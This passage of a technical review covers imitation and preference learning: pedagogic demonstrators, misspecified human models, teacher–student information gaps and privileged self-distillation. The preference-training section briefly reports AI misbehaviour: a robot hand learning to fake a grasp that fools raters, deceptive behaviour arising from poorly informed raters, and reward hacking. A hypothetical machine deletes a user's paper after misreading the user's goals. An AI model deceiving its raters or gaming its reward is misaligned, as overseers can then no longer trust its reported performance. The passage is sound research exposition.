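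The first group took efficient routes. The second group walked across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available and stepped back and forth between safe colours. On average they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. These detours help an observer learn which colours are safe, but they would be pointless for someone only trying to reach the goal.

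Ho and colleagues model this as choosing a demonstration j according to how strongly it would lead an observer to the true reward function R:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

P_obs(R | j) is the probability the observer assigns to R after seeing j, if the observer assumes the person is only doing the task. The larger α is, the more strongly the person favours informative demonstrations. The same idea explains why someone teaching "even numbers" would choose 2, 18 and 202 as examples instead of 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit the rule.

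A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the values of the tiles better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it, even though it assumes that people are only doing it. A student can therefore benefit from teaching without recognizing it as teaching, but could learn still more by recognizing it. For example, avoiding the purple tiles is stronger evidence of danger when the person is trying to be informative than when the person is in a hurry. Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that this depends on a shared understanding, in which the observer knows that the actor intends to convey something as well as to perform the act.

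### Literal and pedagogic readings

A robot that doesn't know whether a person is teaching can mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse. In their terms, a literal person simply pursues the goal, and a literal robot assumes that the person is literal. A pedagogic person acts to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

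In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks either surface with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always picks the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely and then sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal robot concludes that the odds are 2 to 1 that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain of it, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed.

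The table gives the robot's average penalty in this example. As in behaviour cloning, the penalty is calculated from the logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the truth.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Pedagogic robot | infinite | 0 |

The penalty is infinite because a literal person sometimes uses the pavement even when grass is allowed, and the pedagogic robot then wrongly rules out that grass is allowed. A literal robot learning from a pedagogic person is only less certain than it could be.

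Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any task in which person and robot share the same payoff U. With L for literal and P for pedagogic, and the person's letter before the robot's,

$$U_{PP}\ge U_{PL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. Therefore, a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

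They then tested the four pairings on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. However, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts that the pedagogic robot should do better with these people, as it did when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly.

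Real people followed the pedagogic model only loosely when teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who follow the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. The real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

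Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict demonstrations better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, which has two goals and nine demonstrations, one model makes the data four times as probable as another does but gives the true goals a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148). This depends on a second error. The robot considers the goals equally likely, but six of the nine demonstrations come from one of them, and the less predictive model happens to compensate for this. Correcting one wrong assumption can therefore make the conclusion worse if another remains.

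Designers who build both the teacher and the student can make the pedagogic assumption true. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) does this in a toy task where an agent draws two coloured balls to reach one of two goals. Drawing orange then pink reaches both goals, and the pedagogic teacher learned to avoid this sequence because it doesn't reveal which goal is meant. Students learned faster from this teacher than from an ordinary one, and the best combination paired it with a student that expected to be taught.

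### How a mistake becomes a preference

A literal robot still needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. The usual one is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who begins a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A robot that assumes noisy rationality cannot represent such an error, so it has to explain the late start by what the graduate student wants, for instance a wish to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it.

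Suppose meeting the deadline is worth 10 units to the author, and starting two weeks earlier would guarantee this but use up free time worth 2 units. The author believes the later start leaves a 90% chance of finishing on time, so it seems to be worth 9 units, against 8 for the earlier start. By the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the author chooses the later start 73% of the time.

The machine observes many such choices and correctly infers that the later start seems better by one unit. But it knows that the real chance of finishing is only 20%, and it assumes that the author knows this too. For the value v of meeting the deadline it therefore solves

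$$0.2v-(v-2)=1$$

and gets v = 1.25 instead of 10. It concludes that the author hardly cares about the deadline. Further observations make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. If the machine used the author's own figure of 90%, the same data would give v = 10.

If the machine instead wrongly attributes the late start to the author overvaluing immediate rewards, it may wrongly infer that the author enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine such a machine deleting the unfinished paper so that the author can enjoy writing it again.

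The alternative of learning people's errors from data along with their goals is impossible without further assumptions, even with infinite data. Shah and colleagues recount a proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann. Behaviour results from a goal combined with a way of planning, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who plans perfectly for a goal acts exactly like someone who plans as badly as possible for the opposite goal.

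Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. In one version, the machine first saw some tasks for which it knew the person's goal. In another, it assumed the person was close to optimal. The machine then trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning and used it to infer goals from behaviour. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning them. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

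### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of a person will be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. The theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, measured by KL divergence. Each recorded action is also the most probable one for this person, yet the squared error of the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible.

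The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, the person might be far more likely to steer by 3.17 degrees than by 3.16 or 3.18, because 3.17 is in the data. Such a narrow spike in probability hardly affects the divergence, but the machine infers the goal from those exact actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

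They then prove a more favourable result for people whose choices depend smoothly on their goals. Roughly, if an increase in some reward makes an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under a precise version of this condition, which they call strong log-concavity,

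$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred goal and the true one. The right side contains the average divergence between the person's policy π* and the assumed policy π̃ in the situations the person visits. The constant c is larger when action probabilities depend more sharply on the goal. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The condition does not always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

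The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a bound on the divergence for people who give too little weight to future rewards. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person who discounts rewards by 10% per step when the machine assumes 1%, the bound is 900, which is far too high to indicate the size of the error.

In experiments with simulated grids, the inferred reward became gradually less accurate as the researchers made the demonstrator more short-sighted or more overconfident about controlling its movements. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, a machine inferred the landing pad's position from how people flew. The researchers trained a network on demonstrations from ten people to stand in for the human player. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were skilled pilots would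 misplace the pad. As the researchers changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to the human one, the error in the inferred position fell, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the position.

These results are consistent with Milli and Dragan's finding that a better predictive model can be worse for inference. Hong and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on the error that falls as the model of the person improves, but the error itself can still rise for a while below that bound. Their tests were also relatively easy, because the unknown goal was a single number. The theory assumes that the data would identify the goal if the model of the person were correct, which sets aside the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The results are encouraging for a machine whose model of people is already roughly right, but they don't explain how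 to build such a model.

### Wrong models of raters in preference training

Training from comparisons involves the same kind of inference. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which engineers collect comparisons of the student's recent behaviour, fit a reward function to them with the Bradley–Terry formula and train the student to earn that reward. The formula models the rater. It assumes that raters know what the student did and that their choices depend only on how good it was, apart from random error.

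Raters can be wrong about what the student did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites a case in which people judged videos of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some gave the hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's position it seemed to be holding the ball.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 2 units more than this pretence, and raters are fooled 80% of the time. When fooled, they see two equally good grasps and choose at random. Otherwise they choose the real grasp 88% of the time, the rate the formula gives for β = 1. They therefore choose the real grasp in about 58% of all comparisons. A machine that assumes raters always see correctly would infer that the real grasp is worth only 0.31 units more. If pretending is easier to learn, the student may well learn to pretend instead.

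The paper proposes treating each rating as a response to what the rater believed had happened. In this example, a machine given the 80% figure could recover the correct difference of 2 units from the same ratings. But it is difficult to find out what raters believe, and so far the proposal is theoretical. Accounting for raters' beliefs is more pressing when the student can influence them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which analyses raters who see only part of the student's behaviour, cites experiments in which training on ratings from people with incomplete information or too little time led to deceptive behaviour.

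Teachers who give ratings instead of demonstrations can also misjudge the student's abilities. Someone who compares a short route along a cliff with a long detour may prefer the cliff for a sure-footed robot and the detour for a clumsy one. If the rater overestimates the robot, it learns to take the cliff route and will fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent would act optimally.

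Even if raters behave exactly as the formula assumes, the student may be unable to represent what they want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes standard reward models for giving each answer a single score that leaves out how uncertain human preferences are, which makes the student more likely to over-optimize the score. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Every setting of the language model's weights implies some reward function, and DPO searches for the implied function closest to the raters' true one. Usually none matches exactly, and the closest one then depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The trained model may reverse some of the raters'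 preferences or earn less reward on average than before training.

Suppose raters compare answers of one, two and three paragraphs. They prefer two paragraphs to one 73% of the time and two to three 88% of the time, but the model can only learn a uniform preference for longer or shorter answers. If nine in ten comparisons are between two and three paragraphs, and the rest between one and two, DPO trains it to prefer shorter answers, so it favours one paragraph over the two that raters like best. If nine in ten are between one and two, it learns to prefer longer answers and favours three paragraphs over two.

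## When the teacher uses information the student lacks

Even a student with ample capacity can fail to imitate a teacher who acts on information the student lacks. By contrast, a model that can only learn to prefer longer or shorter answers lacks the capacity to represent what its raters want. When the student lacks information, how much it loses depends on how much of the goal is hidden from it and on whether it could find out what it needs by taking actions the teacher never needs to take.

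### The hidden part of the goal

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, calculate how much reward a student can lose because it perceives less than its teacher. They describe each situation s by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s),\qquad \|w^*\|=1$$

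The student receives only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that might drop some of the features. A human driver may respond to a cyclist who looks hesitant, while the car has only readings from its distance sensors and cameras.

Let μ(π) be the total amount of each feature that a policy π collects on average, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is then w*·μ(π). The student looks for a policy whose totals match the teacher's in everything the student receives, as several inverse reinforcement learning methods do. The difference d = μ(π_T) − μ(π_S) can still be large, but Ad = 0, so the student cannot detect it.

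Now split the weights into a seen part and a hidden part, w* = w_seen + w_hidden. The hidden part is the projection of w* onto the changes that A turns into zero, and the seen part is perpendicular to all such changes. This makes w_seen·d zero, so the lost reward is

$$w^*\cdot d \;=\; w_{\text{hidden}}\cdot d\;\le\;\|w_{\text{hidden}}\|\,\|d\|$$

The length of the hidden part is the teaching risk, ρ. It is 0 if the student can register everything that affects the reward and 1 if it can register none of it. For a student that matches the teacher only approximately, with an error below ε in the features it receives, Haug and colleagues prove that

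$$|w^*\cdot d| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho\cdot\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi)$$

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change that the student can detect, and diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. Better imitation lowers ε but does not reduce the term containing ρ.

Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. Each cell has its own feature, so the weights are these five numbers divided by √2.5, which brings their length to 1. A student that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell registers a feature with a weight of zero. The whole goal is hidden from it, and the risk is 1. If the teacher gives it a sensor for the right end, the weights that remain hidden are −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and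 the risk falls to

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1+0.25+0.25}{2.5}}=\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.77$$

With sensors for both ends, the risk is √0.2, or about 0.45. A sensor for the second or fourth cell would have lowered the risk only from 1 to 0.95. The teaching algorithm of Haug and colleagues always reveals the feature that lowers the risk most, so it starts with one of the ends. The student may not need all of the teacher's features, because a single reading proportional to the reward would bring the risk to zero.

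The optimal demonstration in this row goes to the right end as fast as possible and then alternates between the two rightmost cells, which earns 0.75 per step. The mirror-image policy alternates between the two leftmost cells and earns −0.75. Averaged over the starting cells, both policies cross the middle equally often and at the same times, so a student that sees only the middle may learn either one. If the teacher instead goes to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right, the demonstration earns only 0.25 per step, but its mirror image earns −0.25. This demonstration is safer only in the worst case, because a student equally likely to learn either version would average zero with both demonstrations.

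The optimal demonstration also makes little sense in the student's terms. A teacher that starts on the left walks into the middle cell and never returns. It would stay close to the middle if that cell were rewarding, and would not have entered if it were harmful. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that whenever the risk is above zero, the optimal policy looks suboptimal for every goal the student can represent.

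A student can learn correctly from a particular demonstration even when the teaching risk is high. Once the student has a sensor for the right end, it can learn correctly from the optimal demonstration because no other policy spends as much time there. The risk is still 0.77 because it covers every pair of policies that the student might confuse.

### Learning the teacher's average policy

Behaviour cloning does not infer a goal, so it is possible to say more exactly what the student learns. Let o be what the student observes and z the teacher's additional information. The student's probabilities cannot depend on z, so its expected loss depends only on the average of the teacher's probabilities:

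$$\mathbb{E}_{z\mid o}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid o,z)\log\pi_S(a\mid o)\Big]=-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid o)\log\pi_S(a\mid o),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid o}\big[\pi_T(a\mid o,z)\big]$$

This is the same loss as when cloning a teacher that follows the averaged policy π̄, so it is lowest when the student's policy equals π̄. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the result policy averaging.

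Suppose a route has ten forks, each with one correct turn that is random on each journey, and only the teacher has a map showing the correct turns. At any given fork, the teacher turns left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half, for no reason the student can see. The cloned student therefore turns left half the time and completes the route with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. More demonstrations make its estimate of "one half" more precise but don't improve its chance of completing the route.

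Now suppose each fork has a signpost a few steps off the path. A student that walked over to read each one would complete every journey. But the teacher has a map and doesn't need the signposts, so the recordings never show it leaving the path to read one, and the student learns to give leaving the path a probability of zero.

Weihs and colleagues describe a similar failure in a corridor with a goal at one end. Suppose each end is 20 steps from the start and the student can see one step ahead. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. The cloned student steps left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes 19² = 361 steps on average. If it picked a direction and kept walking, it would see an end after 19 steps. On average, the clone reaches the goal after 381 steps, while the student that keeps walking reaches it after 39.

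In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the student faces four doors. One opens only with a code and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth minus 2 each, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows the order and always opens the best door. A student that imitates the teacher without knowing the order picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could have earned 1 point by learning the code. Further training by trial and error may not fix this, because the student must unlearn the habit and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues conclude that in this case imitation is worse than no preparation at all.

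Their remedy is to imitate selectively. They train an auxiliary network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student mostly imitates when this network confidently reproduces the teacher's action, and otherwise mostly learns from rewards. In their experiments, this outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and simpler combinations of the two. However, it requires a reward signal, and engineers often use demonstrations to avoid needing one.

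Extra information does no harm if the student can infer the relevant part of it. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, cite an automated car trained in two stages. One network learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second network learned from the first using only a camera. The method worked because the second network could recover from the image the information the first had used. In the formula, z then adds nothing to o, so the teacher's average policy equals the teacher's policy.

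### Driving with a narrower view than the teacher's

A car should slow down in fog, but if it learns from recordings made in clear weather, it has no demonstrations of this to imitate. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) use this example in *IGDrivSim*, a set of driving tests that restrict what the student perceives.

The first example is a 13-by-13 maze. The teacher always knows where the goal is and walks to it, while the student sees the goal only from nearby. Students that cloned this teacher never learned to search. When the teacher had the same narrow view as the student, the clone quickly became as good as that view allows. The student could therefore learn to search, but the informed teacher never demonstrated searching.

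For the driving tests, Grislain and colleagues used a simulator that replays traffic recorded in six American cities. The students learned from 152,808 recordings of human drivers. Some students received all the recorded data, while others could see only a few metres away or only within a cone of vision. One group learned by cloning alone, and the other combined cloning with reinforcement learning, losing a point for every moment spent in a collision or off the road. The table gives the percentage of 44,097 test scenes in which each kind of student collided with something or left the road.

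| What the student perceives | Collisions: cloning | Collisions: with penalties | Off the road: cloning | Off the road: with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded data | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Circle of 6 metres | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Circle of 4 metres | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Cone of 4 metres | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

With the cone of vision, the penalties also reduced time spent in collisions from 5.7% to 3.7%, and the student departed further from the human driver's path than the clone did. Grislain and colleagues interpret this as behaviour that suits the student's own view and that no driver had demonstrated. Students with penalties braked hard when another vehicle's lane came into view, whereas the human drivers, who had seen it earlier, braked gently.

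The evidence that missing information causes the failures is weaker here than in the maze. The penalties also helped students that received all the recorded data. Grislain and colleagues suggest that even those students lacked some information the drivers had, such as the sound of horns. But the penalties gave students practice in situations that their own driving led to. Such practice can reduce compounding errors, in which small mistakes carry a student into unfamiliar situations, so it could help even a student that perceived everything the driver did. Narrowing the view also did not consistently make clones leave the road more often. They left it in 7.8% of scenes with all the data and 5.7% with a six-metre view.

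### Writers who know more than the model

Language models learn from text written by people who know things that are neither in the text nor already known to the model. Leo Gao argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that this teaches a model to assert things it does not know. Writers who know more than the model have less need to ask questions or look things up, so a model that imitates them learns to do so too rarely.

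When the model lacks a fact h that the writer had, it predicts the text x by averaging over the possibilities:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling a text from this average is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if one had observed it. Suppose a local historian states the year a bridge opened, and the model has narrowed it down to ten equally likely years. Cloning trains the model to give each year a probability of 10% and to use the historian's assured wording. Its answers will be right one time in ten and will never express uncertainty, because the historian had no reason to express any. The model's probabilities correctly represent its uncertainty, but a reader sees only the one year it sampled. Asking the same question several times would show how much the answers vary.

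Gao points out that the failure happens without warning. Engineers can try to put everything the writer knew into the prompt, but if they forget something, the model guesses it and carries on. The opposite mismatch, where the model has more information than the writer, is usually less dangerous. The model will ask for information it doesn't need, and people may underestimate the model.

Imitation can also fail when the teacher and student have the same facts but different abilities. Suppose a writer who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model that imitates this writer but is worse at arithmetic will learn to use one just as rarely, and so will make more mistakes.

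In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained a language model to answer factual questions from memory and varied how many of the training answers were new to it. The model learned the new answers more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the new answers, its tendency to give false ones rose in proportion. This fits Gao's argument, because such training rewards a model for stating answers that its existing knowledge does not support. But learning new facts may also disturb old ones, so averaging may not be the only cause.

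Gao notes that reinforcement learning can correct the overconfidence, because a model that misjudges what it knows gets less reward. This depends on the score for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Guessing the year of the bridge then scores −0.8 on average, so the model learns to say "I don't know". If wrong answers also score 0, guessing averages 0.1 and is the better policy. Gao also warns that a model may exploit flaws in the reward, and hopes for a form of training that makes it easy to correct a model's confidence and hard to change anything else.

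### A teacher that has read the solution

Some recent training methods deliberately give the teacher information that the student lacks. In privileged self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation, one language model serves as both teacher and student. The student copy is given only a mathematics problem and writes an attempt. The teacher copy, which is also given a worked solution, then scores that attempt. The method does not need a larger model because the teacher's advantage comes from the solution.

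Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) measured this advantage in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They cut off attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, at various points and let the model continue with or without extra information. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Information available | Attempt had failed | Attempt had succeeded |
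|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 37 | 95 |
| Worked solution | 77 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 98 |
| Solution to another problem | 32 | 91 |

The teacher's advantage is thus largest on failed attempts, where it depends on information that the student will not have once deployed. These attempts also take up most of the training. About 72% of attempts at this size never reached a verified answer, usually because they hit the length limit.

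Hossain and colleagues prove that, for this kind of training, the student's best policy is the average of the teacher's predictions over all solutions compatible with what the student has seen. The remaining loss is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution, which measures how much one reveals about the other. At a fork where the teacher knows which of two equally likely turns is right, this loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The averaged policy is also at least as uncertain as the teacher's predictions are on average, so imitating an informed teacher should tend to make the student less certain.

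The training runs were consistent with this. At 1.7 billion weights, the student's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its next-token probabilities, reached 0.70, compared with 0.49 for students trained on successful attempts. Although the student was trained to match its teacher, the share of positions where both had the same most probable token fell from 93.2% to 88.8%. Another possible cause is the training's cap on how much each token can contribute to the loss. Hossain and colleagues show that this cap can lower the score of a token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does.

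The advantage of having the solution is also smaller for a more capable student, because a sufficiently good student could derive the solution from the problem. In a model with 4 billion weights, the solution raised the share of failed attempts that were recovered by 17 percentage points, compared with 40 in the smaller model. Self-distillation also helped larger models less, raising the average score on competition mathematics by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion weights, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

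OASIS, the alternative proposed by Hossain and colleagues, trains only on attempts that end in a correct answer. The teacher copy usually receives one of the student's own unsuccessful attempts instead of the solution. The gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points at the three model sizes. OASIS generates eight attempts per problem. The evidence covers one family of models and comes mostly from single training runs. The standard method's poor result at 8 billion weights also depends on the training budget. With larger batches and up to twice as many steps, the standard method scored about two points above the original model, and OASIS led it by only one point.

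Researchers disagree about which attempts are worth training on. Robert and Qader cite a study which found that distillation helps mainly on failed attempts, and that the teacher adds little more than noise when the student is already heading towards a correct answer. That study examined whether the teacher's signal at individual tokens pushed towards success, whereas Hossain and colleagues compared accuracy after training. Both results could be true if the signal on a failed attempt often points towards the right answer but relies on a step that the student cannot find without the solution.

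### Lost doubt and references to hidden solutions

Imitating a teacher that knows the answer can also remove habits that the student needs. Models trained to reason at length write words such as "wait" and "maybe" when they reconsider a step. When the teacher is a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt, it gives these words a lower probability, and the student learns to leave them out. Robert and Qader report relative losses of up to 17% in these models. Giving the teacher the same kind of information helped models trained to follow instructions, so the harm depends on what the student could already do.

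An average score does not always reflect all the damage. In one experiment that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on solutions it already favoured and had lost some of the rarer ones. Its next-token probabilities were still more spread out than those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Higher entropy, of the kind Hossain and colleagues observed, therefore does not guarantee that a model explores more solutions.

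A trained student may even refer to the information it lacks. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, shows a model that appeals to a "reference solution" in its answer, although its prompt does not contain one. Zhang's method uses two teacher copies, one that sees the first half of the solution and one that sees all of it. The student learns from a mixture of their predictions for each token v:

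$$\log q_\lambda(v)=\log q_{\text{half}}(v)+\lambda\big[\log q_{\text{full}}(v)-\log q_{\text{half}}(v)\big]-C$$

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. The student imitates the half-informed teacher when λ = 0 and the fully informed teacher when λ = 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one of which jumps ahead to the final answer. The half-informed teacher gives that token a probability of 20%, and the fully informed teacher gives it 80%. With λ = 0.5, the student's target for that token is 50%, so the end of the solution influences the student's next step but doesn't determine it.

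The method scored 2.3 points higher on average than imitation of the fully informed teacher, and it reduced unsupported shortcuts by 21.7%. The comparison used a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, programming, science and medical questions. Zhang also found that when solutions were long, the copy given only the first half was sometimes a better teacher than the copy given the full solution.

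The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On a general examination benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step. Hints can lead the teacher to produce reasoning that the student can reproduce, whereas the final answer may let the teacher skip the reasoning.

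### Restricting the teacher to what the student can see

If engineers train the teacher themselves, they can train it to behave in ways that the student can copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward when its action differs from what the student would do. In simplified form, the teacher maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

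The teacher, the student and a stand-in for the student learn together. The stand-in predicts the student's actions from the teacher's observations, so the simulator doesn't have to produce a camera image at every step.

In an example maze, the shortest route crosses a field of lava along safe cells. The student cannot distinguish these cells from lava, so it fails when it imitates a teacher that takes the shortcut. A teacher trained with the penalty walks around the field instead. This detour is worse by the teacher's standards, but the student copies it successfully.

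Messikommer and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to fly past pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, but the student had only a camera with a limited field of view. Teachers trained in the ordinary way could fly sideways without looking where they were going, while teachers trained with the penalty learned to point the camera in the direction of flight. Their students succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 5% for behaviour cloning. Much of that improvement did not come from changing the teacher, because a version in which teacher and student shared the final layer of their networks, but the student did not influence the teacher, already reached 38%. Even the 46% rate was far below that of the teachers, which succeeded more than 98% of the time.

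In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and its own body could block the camera's view of the handle. Teachers trained with the penalty learned to keep the handle visible. Success ranged from 77% to 95% depending on the weight of the penalty, compared with 61% when the student did not influence the teacher.

With a penalty, the teacher can still use hidden information if the extra reward is large enough. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, try to remove that information from the teacher's input. Their method trains two networks, one on the teacher's observations and one on the student's, to produce nearly identical encodings of the same state and different encodings of different states. Information that only one side has does not help match the encodings, so the networks tend to discard it. The teacher then learns the task by reinforcement learning from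 the encodings alone. After training, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder, so there is no separate imitation step.

The researchers tested this in four simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent must reach one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to see more. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where the boxes are in a room that the student sees through a camera. The table shows the students' success rates, which for CollectHealth are the percentage of boxes collected.

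| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| Student-informed teacher | 37 | 74 | 49 |
| RAIL | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100 | 100 | 78 |

In the fourth task, a simulated running robot sees only half of its camera image. RAIL scored 2,510 on average, compared with 721 for the student of a student-informed teacher and 1,824 for reinforcement learning without a teacher. The behaviour-cloning student scored below zero.

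A control experiment supports the explanation that missing information caused the failures. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations in the first three tasks, all the older imitation methods succeeded every time. They also tested whether the encodings in Corners still contained the hidden target. A separate network could predict the correct corner from the encodings only 25.4% of the time, about chance level, but it always recovered the agent's position. When they let the task reward change the encoders, the encodings contained the hidden information again, and the student's success in Corners fell to 28%.

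A teacher without the hidden information has to search, and a student can imitate that search. In Corners, a route that visits all four corners takes 28 moves, well within the limit of 60. But students that learned Corners and TunnelVision without a teacher did as well as those trained with RAIL, so these tasks show only that RAIL avoids the harm done by an over-informed teacher. The evidence that having a teacher helps comes from the two tasks with camera images, where RAIL did better than reinforcement learning alone.

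RAIL requires paired observations of the same states from both points of view, and Mammadov and colleagues don't guarantee that the encoders will discard everything the student lacks. Both methods also require a teacher that engineers can retrain, which rules out recordings of people. Human teachers could instead perform the task while seeing only the student's camera image. They would then have to slow down and look around, so the student would have examples of that behavior.

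## How imitation errors carry the student into undemonstrated situations

A student that perceives everything its teacher perceives will still make some mistakes, because it learns from a limited number of demonstrations. When a student acts, a mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a mistake in labelling photographs affects only one label. If a student driving a car steers slightly too far to the right, its next camera image shows the road from a position that rarely appears in a good driver's recordings. A good driver corrects a drift within centimetres, so the recordings never show how to get back from the verge.

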